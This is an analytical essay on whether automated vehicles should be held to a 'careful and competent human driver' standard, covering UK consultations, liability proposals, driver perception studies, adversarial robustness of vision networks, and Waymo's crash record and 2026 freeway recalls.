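William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have developed this argument furthest. They start from a gap in American law. A pedestrian hit by a human driver who ran a red light can sue for negligence by showing that the driver did not take reasonable care. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that the pedestrian cannot do this if a computer was driving, because that kind of negligence applies to people, not products. The pedestrian has to bring a product liability claim instead, which costs more and is harder to win against a car company.

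Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". Victims could then sue the manufacturer for negligent driving by its system. Manufacturers would keep the usual defences, so a careless pedestrian might recover less in damages. The US federal government would still regulate vehicle equipment, and the states would still regulate drivers.

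*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes comparing automated vehicles with a "reasonable driver" rather than an average one. Victims could still bring product liability claims, but they would no longer depend on them after an everyday crash.

The main example in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) is a car whose owner is asleep in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited him to be. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing. A human driver would probably be liable simply for breaking the traffic law. Koopman and Widen want the same result for the computer driver, with the manufacturer responsible.

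They reject the reply that the system saves lives overall. Someone who has saved a thousand people, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". In another example, automated vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They doubt the public would accept this.

Widen and Koopman write about driving behaviour, and the human-equivalence standard goes further by covering perception. For example, tape on a 30 sign might lead a vehicle to read 80, and the vehicle might then hit a cyclist. In a product liability claim, the cyclist's lawyers might have to examine the network and its training to show that the design was defective. In a negligence claim, they could show the jury a photograph of the sign and ask whether an attentive driver would have read it correctly.

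Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, applied the comparison to a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a Californian school in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman objected that this considered only how a driver would react after the child came into view. He argued that a careful and competent driver would already have been taking extra care, because it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. If he is right, "judgement" in the human-equivalence standard has to include anticipating hazards from the surroundings as well as reacting to visible ones.

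Not everyone agrees that the law needs to change. In April 2026 Missouri legislators were considering bills to assign liability for negligent operation of an automated vehicle as well as for product defects. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed them in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), arguing that courts can adapt existing law and that nobody has shown it to be inadequate. An interview published by the Center for Auto Safety, *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, gives this argument some support. In it, Widen says the robotaxi company Cruise accepted that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care. But Cruise's position does not bind its competitors, so a victim could not count on another manufacturer to accept the same duty.

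### Why Britain chose "equivalent"

The British government's reasons for using the careful driver as its benchmark are more practical. In its June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport gave three reasons for not proposing a higher level of safety:

- Nobody had defined a higher standard, and industry respondents said that nobody could measure one. Many of the behaviours that people suggested for it, such as obeying traffic rules, were also on their lists for careful and competent driving.
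- The UN regulation uses the careful driver too, so a higher British level might add to what developers must do elsewhere.
- Extra requirements would probably slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

The department expects those benefits even at the equivalent level, because the average it wants to improve on includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because "careful and competent" has no clear definition either. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) observe in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century. For perception alone, a higher standard is not hard to describe. A regulator could require a vehicle to read signs as well as a careful driver does and also check them against a map. The argument about delay is stronger, although the department also cites survey research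 by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

The department also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and because collision figures would be available only after the minister had authorised the vehicle, whereas an assessor can observe its behaviour beforehand.

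### How the public describes good driving

Judging driving by behaviour rather than statistics also fits how people talk about it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Participants talked about behaviour, such as being considerate to other road users. They did not mention casualty rates unprompted, and most knew little about them.

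The share of workshop participants who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The share who agreed that it could apply to both people and machines rose from about 55% to 89%. The sample was small and not representative, and the researchers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful driver well above the average one. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood this difference, so the increase was partly due to the explanation.

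The workshops give less support to strict equivalence with human perception. Some non-drivers in Leicester expected an automated vehicle to respond correctly to a sign even when something was blocking it, which they would not ask of a careful person. When the researchers asked participants which kind of evidence they trusted most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful driver.

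### One crash and every possible scene

The obvious objection to borrowing a standard from the courts is that courts apply it after the event. A judge or jury asks what a careful driver would have done in one crash, with the sign in evidence, whereas an engineer must decide in advance for every scene the vehicle might meet. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes this distinction in a set of slides, writing that a reasonable driver, a reasonable vehicle and a reasonable designer "are not the same".

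The human-equivalence condition is extremely strict as a design requirement, because it applies to every possible alteration of every scene and a single failure breaches it. No manufacturer could prove that its network had no such failures. Faulty software may also misread the same sign in every automated vehicle that passes it, whereas a person who misreads the sign makes one mistake.

A defender can answer by separating what counts as an error from how many errors are tolerable. The careful driver settles what counts as an error. The design requirement is then a limit on how often errors happen. In the notation used earlier, with D for the driver's judgement and M for the machine's output, it becomes:

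**P( M(x′) ≠ M(x), given that D(x′) = D(x) ) ≤ ε**

The machine's output may change in no more than a small fraction, ε, of the altered scenes that leave the careful driver's judgement unchanged. A manufacturer would have to show before approval that its system stayed within this limit. After a crash, a court would still compare the system's behaviour in that one event with careful driving, and the manufacturer could be liable even if the system's overall error rate was very low.

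Society already treats human drivers this way. A driving test samples a person's behaviour, and passing it is no defence to a later charge of careless driving. The Department for Transport hopes to use its behavioural principles to authorise vehicles and later to help judge collisions. Two British agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes for automated vehicles.

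The fear of later claims should also affect how manufacturers design the system. Koopman wants them to bear the liability because they are the ones who can make it safer. But the industry's own standards may also shape liability. Avraham (2026), in *Private Standards as Swords and Shields for Autonomous Vehicles*, reviews an argument by the law professor Gary Marchant that private technical standards will become the real baseline for reasonable care in court. If so, a jury might ask whether the manufacturer followed an industry document, and the careful driver would matter only as far as that document mentioned one.

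The reply does not fully deal with attacks. A probability makes sense for rain and worn paint, which occur at some natural rate, but an attacker deliberately picks the scenes where the machine fails. For attacks, testers would have to measure ε on the hardest scenes they could find, and the result would depend on how thoroughly they searched. Koopman and Widen also treat the comparison as only one of several conditions. They want negligent driving by computers to be vanishingly rare, and they list five others, including lower overall risk than human driving and no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups.

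The careful driver standard also does not set a value for ε. A regulator would have to choose one, which would involve the same political judgement about acceptable risk that the Law Commissions left to ministers.

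## The case that the bar is too low

Critics who want a higher bar object that the standard allows a vehicle to misread anything a careful driver would also misread, however small a regulator makes ε.

Britain's Department for Transport received 80 responses to the government's 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations such as insurers, road safety groups and vehicle developers. Of the 58 that discussed a standard equivalent to careful and competent human drivers, "a number" found it too low, but the department doesn't say how many. These respondents thought the standard implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths and serious injuries. They called it unambitious for machines that can detect objects better than people and don't get distracted. They also expected the public to be less forgiving of machines.

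The Law Commissions had heard similar views in their own consultation. Of the 89 people and organisations that answered their question about safety standards, 22 chose the competent and careful driver, 24 chose the average driver, and 38 proposed variations or something else. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on its network by 2041, wanted vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver and to keep improving. Momentum Transport Consultancy argued against using humans as the yardstick, because the goal is to eliminate collisions. The project Driverless Futures? cited early research suggesting that many people want self-driving cars to be at least 100 times safer than conventional ones.

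These responses concern safety overall. Whether the bar is also too low for perception depends on how often careful drivers misperceive the road, what a vehicle can detect that they can't, and what happens when many vehicles share a fault.

### What drivers fail to notice

Drivers sometimes overlook things in plain view, and motorcycles at junctions are a well-studied example. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) cites an in-depth British study in which more than a quarter of fatal motorcycle crashes involved another road user moving into the rider's path. That is about 90 deaths a year in the UK. Researchers often call such crashes "looked but failed to see", on the theory that the driver looked towards the motorcycle without noticing it.

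To find out what drivers take in at a junction, the researchers put volunteers in a full-sized car surrounded by a projected driving scene. In their first study, 30 drivers repeatedly approached a crossroads with one vehicle coming from the left and another from the right. On some runs the screen went white as the driver reached the junction, and the driver had to name both vehicles and point to where they had been. Drivers left out one of the two on 20 occasions, or 7.4% of the runs analysed. Fourteen of the 20 unreported vehicles were motorcycles.

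Some of those drivers might not have meant to pull out. In two further studies, with 30 and 45 drivers, the researchers measured the smallest gap in traffic each driver would accept. They then stopped the simulation just as the driver began to cross in front of the oncoming vehicles. Drivers failed to report the motorcycle on 13% of occasions in the second study and 18% in the third.

The drivers in the third study wore glasses that tracked their gaze. In 11 of the 16 cases where a driver failed to report the motorcycle, the driver had looked straight at it. These looks lasted about as long as looks at motorcycles that drivers did report. But an average of 2.2 seconds passed between the last look and pulling out, compared with 1.0 second when drivers reported the motorcycle, and the drivers turned their heads more often in between. Robbins and colleagues suggest that some drivers see the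 motorcycle and then forget it while they check the other direction. Eleven cases are too few to settle the cause, and the researchers acknowledge that a failure of memory is hard to distinguish from a failure of perception.

A computer has no comparable reason to drop a motorcycle from its list of detected objects after two seconds. If it did, a regulator who had based D, the driver's judgement, on these volunteers' answers would sometimes have to excuse the error.

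A defender of the standard can object that these volunteers were not careful and competent drivers. Most were in their twenties or younger, and nobody had selected them for their driving. The careful driver in British law also notices whatever a driver in that position ought to notice, so a court would probably find that someone who pulled out in front of a clearly visible motorcycle fell below the standard. This objection is a good one if D stands for an ideal driver, but it is less helpful for writing a test, because the measurements must come from real people, who sometimes fail to notice motorcycles.

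The defence is also weaker at night, when the limits of eyesight affect everyone. In *Seeing pedestrians at night*, Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell (2014) tested 32 drivers whose eyesight was good enough to hold a licence. On a closed road in Australia, the drivers used dipped headlights and drove towards a pedestrian who was walking on the spot beside the road. They tapped a pad as soon as they were confident they had recognised a person.

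| Group or condition | Average distance at which drivers recognised the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Younger drivers (average age 24) | 252 m |
| Older drivers (average age 72) | 129 m |
| Pedestrian in a reflective vest | 132 m |
| Pedestrian in the vest, with reflective strips on the elbows, wrists, knees and ankles | 249 m |

At 60 km/h, a car takes about seven seconds to cover the difference between the two age groups' distances. Drivers in both groups may be careful, so a regulator would have to decide which group's eyesight to use as the standard.

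The experiment was in some ways easier than ordinary driving. The drivers knew to look for pedestrians, and both outfits were reflective, whereas many people walk at night in dark clothes. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of research, describes two experiments by Graf and Krebs on drivers who did not know there was anything to look for. The objects beside the road included a small carton, a car muffler and a model of a pedestrian. Drivers noticed them later at night than in daylight, and high beams helped only slightly.

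Wood and colleagues also cite crash analyses showing that the death rate in pedestrian crashes is up to seven times higher at night. These analyses link the difference to poor visibility, not to tired or drunk drivers. The careful-driver standard excludes drunk and exhausted drivers, but it would leave most of this problem in place.

A careful driver who sees poorly at night can compensate by slowing down or staying at home. The older drivers in Wood and colleagues' study did only 13% of their driving at night, compared with 46% for the younger ones. A standard for perception alone would not cover these decisions about how and when to drive. A vehicle could meet such a standard even if it recognised pedestrians no earlier than a careful 72-year-old does and drove as fast as a confident 24-year-old.

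### Missing signs

A missing sign can deceive a driver as effectively as an altered one. The Utah Supreme Court's *State v. Hallett* (1980) describes an example. One evening in September 1977, Kelly Hallett and a friend bent over a stop sign near Salt Lake City until it was parallel to the ground. At about nine the next morning, Betty Jean Carley drove into the junction, and a car on the other road hit hers and killed her. Hallett was convicted of negligent homicide. On appeal, he argued that Carley had caused her own death by speeding. The judges replied that even if she had been speeding, it was reasonable to assume she would have obeyed the sign had it been there.

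A better-known case from Florida is less clear. Three 18-year-olds died in February 1996 when they drove past a fallen stop sign near midnight and a lorry hit their car. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. The defendants had admitted stealing about 20 road signs but denied touching this one. The Florida District Court of Appeal called the case "extremely close" in *Cole v. State* (2001) and reversed one defendant's manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing remarks.

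According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the court also reversed the other two defendants' manslaughter convictions, and prosecutors dropped the charges that May. The trial had left it unclear who or what brought the sign down. A defence expert thought something had pushed it over, and one witness had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before the crash.

Other drivers passed the missing sign without crashing. At least 11 trial witnesses had noticed it on the ground in the 24 hours before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), and none had reported it. Some may have known the junction or passed it in daylight. Two court cases cannot show how often a missing sign fools a careful driver, only that the consequences can be fatal.

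If an automated vehicle had driven through the Florida junction that night, and a careful stranger would not have known to stop, the vehicle's perception would have met the human-equivalence standard even if its map included the stop sign. Critics can reasonably say that a manufacturer should not be able to rely on a stranger's ignorance when its own vehicle had the information. The manufacturer would also struggle to call the problem unforeseeable, since a county engineer told the Los Angeles Times that vandalism, theft or collisions affected about a quarter of all the signs ever put up in the area.

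A vehicle whose map shows a stop sign that it can't detect has a reason to slow down, even though a highway authority may have removed the sign on purpose. The vehicle could also report the missing sign, which none of the 11 witnesses did.

### Sensors that people lack

Critics can make a similar argument about lidar and radar. Suppose someone builds a wall across a road and paints it with a picture of the road continuing, well enough to deceive a careful driver. A vehicle that relied on cameras might make the same mistake, and it could hit the wall without breaching the human-equivalence standard. A lidar would register a solid surface, because it measures distance and the picture has no depth. If the vehicle had a lidar and its software ignored the reading, it would be a poor excuse that a person would have crashed too. (Testers have tried painted scenes on real cars.)

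Pedestrians in the dark are much more common than painted walls. Lidar works without daylight, so a vehicle that has it need not share the limits that Wood and colleagues measured in human eyes. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence wanted automated vehicles to identify hazards better than humans do. They also wanted the vehicles to perceive and respond to a hazard in less than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver.

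Under the present proposal, a vehicle fails if it misjudges a scene that a careful driver would have judged correctly. A stricter rule could also count it as a failure if the vehicle misjudges a scene when competent analysis of its own sensor data and map would have given the right answer. This second condition would cover both the painted wall and the missing stop sign. It resembles the British criminal test for careless driving, which takes into account anything the accused actually knew.

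Judging each vehicle by its own sensors would give manufacturers a reason to leave out lidar. A vehicle with lidar would have to detect the painted wall, but one with only cameras would not, so a manufacturer that left out lidar would save money and face a weaker rule. A regulator could avoid this by judging every vehicle against the sensors that a reasonable manufacturer would fit, but it would then have to decide whether lidar is necessary. Manufacturers disagree about that, and the draft UN guidance calls for a technology-neutral comparison.

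Extra sensors also produce extra errors. If the software braked whenever one sensor reported something the others did not, it would often brake for nothing. The second condition should therefore depend on what a competent analysis of all the data would conclude, not on whether any single sensor happened to be right. This condition is harder to test than a comparison with a driver, because engineers may disagree about what the data supported.

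The argument is weaker for some vehicles than for others. As some respondents told the Department for Transport, camera-based systems may be unable to detect objects beyond the range of human eyesight and can perform poorly in bad weather. A careful driver may already be a demanding standard for vehicles that rely on them.

Thatcham Research, which works for British insurers, suggested to the Law Commissions a benchmark that includes some of these sensors. It would compare an automated vehicle with a competent human driver who is using the most advanced driver assistance available in the UK. The standard would still be a human driver, but it would rise as ordinary cars improve. If ordinary cars could detect the painted wall and warn their drivers, an automated vehicle would have to detect it too.

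### One weakness in a whole fleet

Human drivers differ in eyesight, experience and attention, whereas vehicles with the same sensors and software are likely to make the same mistakes. The consultancy KPMG told the Law Commissions that a machine's errors could multiply in a way human errors would not. Several respondents in 2025 also feared that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

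A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass an altered speed limit sign. If people are driving, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of misreading it, the expected number of misreadings is:

**1,000 × 0.01 = 10**

The actual number would vary by chance, usually between about 4 and 16. If all 1,000 vehicles are automated, run the same software and misread the sign every time, there will be 1,000 misreadings, or 100 times the expected 10.

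Few physical attacks work every time. If an attack has probability q of working on any one automated vehicle, the expected number of misreadings among 1,000 such vehicles is 1,000 × q.

| How often the attack works | Misreadings by 1,000 automated vehicles | Compared with 10 by human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1,000 | 100 times as many |
| 1 time in 2 | 500 | 50 times as many |
| 1 time in 10 | 100 | 10 times as many |
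| 1 time in 100 | 10 | The same |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 | One tenth as many |

The fleet therefore does worse than the drivers unless the attack fails at least 99 times in 100.

Software can improve these odds by combining several camera frames. Suppose the attack flips the label in 30% of frames, and the vehicle takes a majority vote over 21 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, about 26 in 1,000 vehicles would misread the sign. But successive frames show the same sticker from nearly the same place. If the attack flipped the label in either all 21 frames or none, voting would not help, and about 300 in 1,000 vehicles would misread the sign. The true figure would probably be in between, and a manufacturer could find it only by driving past the sign repeatedly.

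The timing of errors matters as well as their number. An attack on a road sign that works 1 time in 100 might succeed at random, or it might fool every vehicle during a particular quarter of an hour, when the sun is at the right angle. If 1,000 vehicles pass the sign, spread evenly over the day, both patterns produce about 10 misreadings, but in the second, about 10 vehicles in a row misread the sign.

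Assuming that people err independently makes human drivers look better than they are. Low sun dazzles everyone who drives towards it, and a missing stop sign can mislead any stranger who passes at night. A fleet's fault is also easier to correct. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the sign each day, and the manufacturer fixes the software after one day. The fleet will have made 1,000 errors. Human drivers, at 10 errors a day, would make as many in 100 days if nobody repaired the sign. But a fast fix depends on someone noticing the problem quickly, and an attacker may already be working on a different sign.

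If 99 drivers in 100 read a sign correctly and a fleet always misreads it, the fleet already breaches the human-equivalence standard, so this example alone does not show that the bar is too low. The argument is stronger for a sign that fools most people but not all. If 60% of careful drivers misread the sign, and D stands for the most common answer, the fleet can misread it every time without breaching the standard. Over 1,000 encounters, the fleet would make 1,000 errors, compared with 600 for careful drivers.

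Averages can also hide a shared weakness. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 automated vehicles each pass 1,000 different altered signs. The human drivers misread every sign 1% of the time, which makes 10 errors per sign and 10,000 in total. The automated vehicles all misread the same 10 signs and read the other 990 correctly, so they also make 10,000 errors. A regulator who compared only average error rates would consider the two groups equal. But an attacker who discovered one of the 10 signs could copy it all over a city, and every copy might fool every automated vehicle. No sign would work this way on the human drivers, who misread each one equally often.

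If the standard allows an error rate of ε, the regulator should therefore limit the error rate for each type of alteration as well as the average across all types. That would be stricter than matching human drivers overall, but it would still use a careful driver's judgement to decide what counts as an error.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the careful-driver standard point out that it is already well above average. The Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) calls the safety bar "high" for this reason. The Law Commissions noted that competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents.

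This reply is strong for driving as a whole but weaker for perception, because a sober, attentive person can still forget a motorcycle or fail to recognise a pedestrian in the dark. Careful and average drivers probably differ less in how often they make errors like these than in how often they crash, though none of these experiments compared the two groups.

Another reply is that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the careful driver as a minimum. The law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* accordingly describes the aim as safety equal to or better than that of careful drivers. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence accepted the careful-driver standard on this basis, and others wanted the government to reassess it regularly as technology improved. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had suggested a timetable to the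 Law Commissions in which vehicles would begin 5 to 10% safer than the average driver and improve by about another 5% every other year.

A minimum leads to better vehicles only if ministers raise it or manufacturers choose to exceed it. The government's draft principles use the word "equivalent". The human-equivalence standard could serve as a minimum, with further duties for vehicles that have better sensors, but someone would have to write them.

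The Act's second aim is that automated vehicles should make British roads safer overall, which the Department for Transport's consultation discusses separately from the careful-driver comparison. This aim would prevent a government from being satisfied with vehicles that matched careful drivers on paper while casualties rose. It would do much less about deception, because altered signs may be too rare to affect national casualty figures. Risk can also shift from one group to another without showing in the total. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. A system that often overlooked motorcycles could still improve the total if it protected enough car passengers.

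A higher bar would also have drawbacks. Besides delay, respondents in 2025 expected higher costs for developers and perhaps fewer companies in the market. One respondent warned that automated vehicles might strike other road users as excessively cautious. This could well happen if a vehicle slowed down every time its cameras, lidar and map conflicted.

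## The case that the bar is too high or of the wrong kind

Requiring automated vehicles to be as hard to fool as a careful human driver could delay their introduction, as could a stricter standard. No published test has shown a vision network that gives the right answer whenever people do. A regulator who strictly enforced equivalence with humans would therefore have to keep every automated vehicle off the road, even one that injured far fewer people than human drivers do. Some critics conclude that the standard is too high. Others think it is the wrong kind of standard, however strict, because they care about how much harm vehicles cause rather than whether vehicles see as people do.

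### How well hardened networks resist attack

RobustBench, the most widely used ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, gives a rough idea of how far networks are from the standard. Its testers run a set of four automatic attacks on each photograph, and a classifier scores only if it still names the main object correctly after all of them. The attacks may alter every pixel, but only slightly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 classifiers from the ranking, all of them trained to resist attack. These are the results of the most robust classifier on each of three tests:

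| Test | Largest change to a colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Correct on untouched photographs | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 categories) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 categories) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |

If people would still name all the attacked photographs correctly, the last column measures ε, the error rate that a tolerant version of the standard would limit. For the ImageNet classifier, ε is about 0.21, which is about 200 times the limit if a regulator allowed one error in 1,000.

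The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so these scores may understate what engineers can now do. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still uses classifiers with similar scores as examples of the state of the art. The best of them got 62.3% of attacked ImageNet photographs right.

These figures don't mean that a car would misread a fifth of altered signs. The test is harsher than the road because the attacker can adjust every pixel separately, but it is also milder because tape and paint change an image far more. It also uses single photographs, whereas a vehicle sees a sign in many frames and may have a map or lidar to check against. Tests of driving perception vary so much in their attacks and measures that there is no single best score to compare with these figures. Bhupathiraju and colleagues,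 for instance, reported the effect of their attack on stereo cameras in metres of distance error.

Hardening a network also tends to make it worse at classifying ordinary photographs. The best undefended ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison scored 91.0%, about 12 points more than the most robust one. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but when Bunzel compared each hardened classifier with an undefended one of the same design, the average gap was still 8.5 points. The gap has narrowed over the years, but none of the 186 hardened classifiers matched the best undefended one.

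Hardening a network against altered signs could cause more errors than it prevents if the network then misreads more ordinary signs. Suppose a fleet passes a million signs, of which 100 have been tampered with. An undefended network misreads all 100, plus 0.1% of the rest, for a total of about 1,100 errors. A hardened network misreads only 20 of the altered signs but 0.2% of the rest, for a total of about 2,020. Hardening prevents 80 errors and adds about 1,000, yet a rule based only on altered signs would favour the hardened network. These numbers are invented, and real networks may do better or worse.

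Resistance to small changes doesn't make a network classify images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four classifiers hardened against such changes confidently disagreed. For example, one labeled a picture a race car and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

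The average had to be near half, because exactly one of the two classifiers had to agree with each answer. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which is more informative. The researchers also tested 17 hardened classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were artificial and the researchers had searched for hard cases, so the gap on ordinary road scenes is probably smaller.

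All this counts heavily against a rule of zero errors, but less against a rule with a realistic ε, tested on alterations that someone could make to a real sign. The critics still need to show that vehicles that fall short of the standard are worth having on the road, and they rely on crash statistics to do so.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 the robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

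| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's vehicles had about 182, whoever was at fault.

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo adjusted them to reflect the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because the US regulator estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

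*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general finding with a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo lists the institute as a research partner, so the institute is not completely independent.

Waymo's vehicles had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers. At that rate, if a strict rule kept a fleet from driving 200 million miles and average human drivers covered that distance instead, there would be about 620 more injury crashes. Waymo also cites RAND modelling, which found that introducing vehicles slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

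However, this comparison is with the average driver rather than a careful one. Waymo would like a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. To be as safe as Waymo's robotaxis, careful drivers would need a rate of injury crashes less than a fifth of the average, which would be remarkably low because the count includes crashes that someone else caused. The robotaxis therefore plausibly match careful drivers on city streets, but nobody has measured this. Waymo also has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

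The statistics describe whole journeys and do not isolate perception. The critics can accept this, since their point is that the outcome matters more.

### Why the record reveals little about attacks

A low crash rate on ordinary roads shows how a vehicle copes with what it usually meets. If a is the share of miles on which someone has set up an attack, r₀ the crash rate on ordinary miles and r₁ the rate on attacked miles, then:

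**overall crash rate = (1 − a) × r₀ + a × r₁**

When a is close to zero, the overall rate is almost the same as r₀, whatever r₁ is.

In an extreme case, one mile in 10 million would contain an attack, and every attack would cause an injury crash that a human driver would have avoided. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 27 crashes to Waymo's 182. The reduction would fall from 82% to 80%, and hardly anyone would notice. If attacks then became 100 times as common, they would cause about 2,700 crashes, and the fleet would have nearly three times as many injury crashes as human drivers, even though the vehicles themselves were no worse than before.

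Nobody has published a value of *a* for Waymo's fleet. The company sorts crashes into 11 types, such as head-on collisions and crashes with cyclists, and none of them is for tampering. The past is also a poor guide to future attacks, because a larger fleet is a more tempting target and a successful attack attracts imitators. A critic who uses the crash record to argue that the standard is unnecessary has to assume that attacks will remain rare, which may prove correct but can't be established from that record.

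### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo's freeway driving shows that vehicles with a good crash record can still make errors a careful driver probably would not, even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six events in April in which Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software on all of them by 29 June. The update made the vehicles better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

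The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles kept entering zones where people were working.

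Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. It then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

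Road crews put out cones and signs so that drivers will recognise a closure. A careful driver would probably have recognised these closures, although nobody has tested people at these sites. It is less certain that the vehicles' perception failed. In the report on the spring events, Waymo said the vehicles had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only a failure to recognise the zone would breach the human-equivalence standard.

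These events do not contradict the 82% figure, because the comparison behind it could not have included them. It leaves out freeways, ends in June, and counts only crashes, so a road worker who had to jump clear of a robotaxi would not appear in it. For supporters of the standard, this is a good reason to judge errors directly rather than wait for injuries. Critics can reply that California dealt with the danger by finding the risk too high, without any rule about human perception.

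The episodes also weaken the argument that a manufacturer can easily correct a fault across its whole fleet. Waymo updated every vehicle within six weeks of the May events, but the same kind of error happened again in November.

### Positive risk balance

Critics who want to judge vehicles by total harm often use the term "positive risk balance", which means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers would. If each kind of crash i has a probability p and a severity s, the condition is:

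**Σ pᵢsᵢ for automated vehicles < Σ pᵢsᵢ for human drivers**

A misread sign matters here only as far as it adds to the left-hand side. If a vehicle misreads a taped 30 sign as 80 but never exceeds 30 because of the traffic ahead, the error adds almost nothing, yet the human-equivalence standard still counts it as a breach.

The idea comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport ministry, which published 20 rules in June 2017. One rule says that authorities may license automated systems only if they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Another says that if the balance is fundamentally positive, risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the systems off the road. This is close to the feasibility argument, because a weakness that engineers cannot yet fix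 would not bar a vehicle that makes the roads safer.

The German rules give less support to a pure calculation of harm than the slogan implies. The words "at least" make the positive balance a minimum, and the same rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. In a separate rule on attacks, the commission considered automated driving justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do so much harm that people permanently lost confidence in road transport. An official who followed the commission would therefore have to consider what an attacker might do to a fleet as well as the fleet's crash record.

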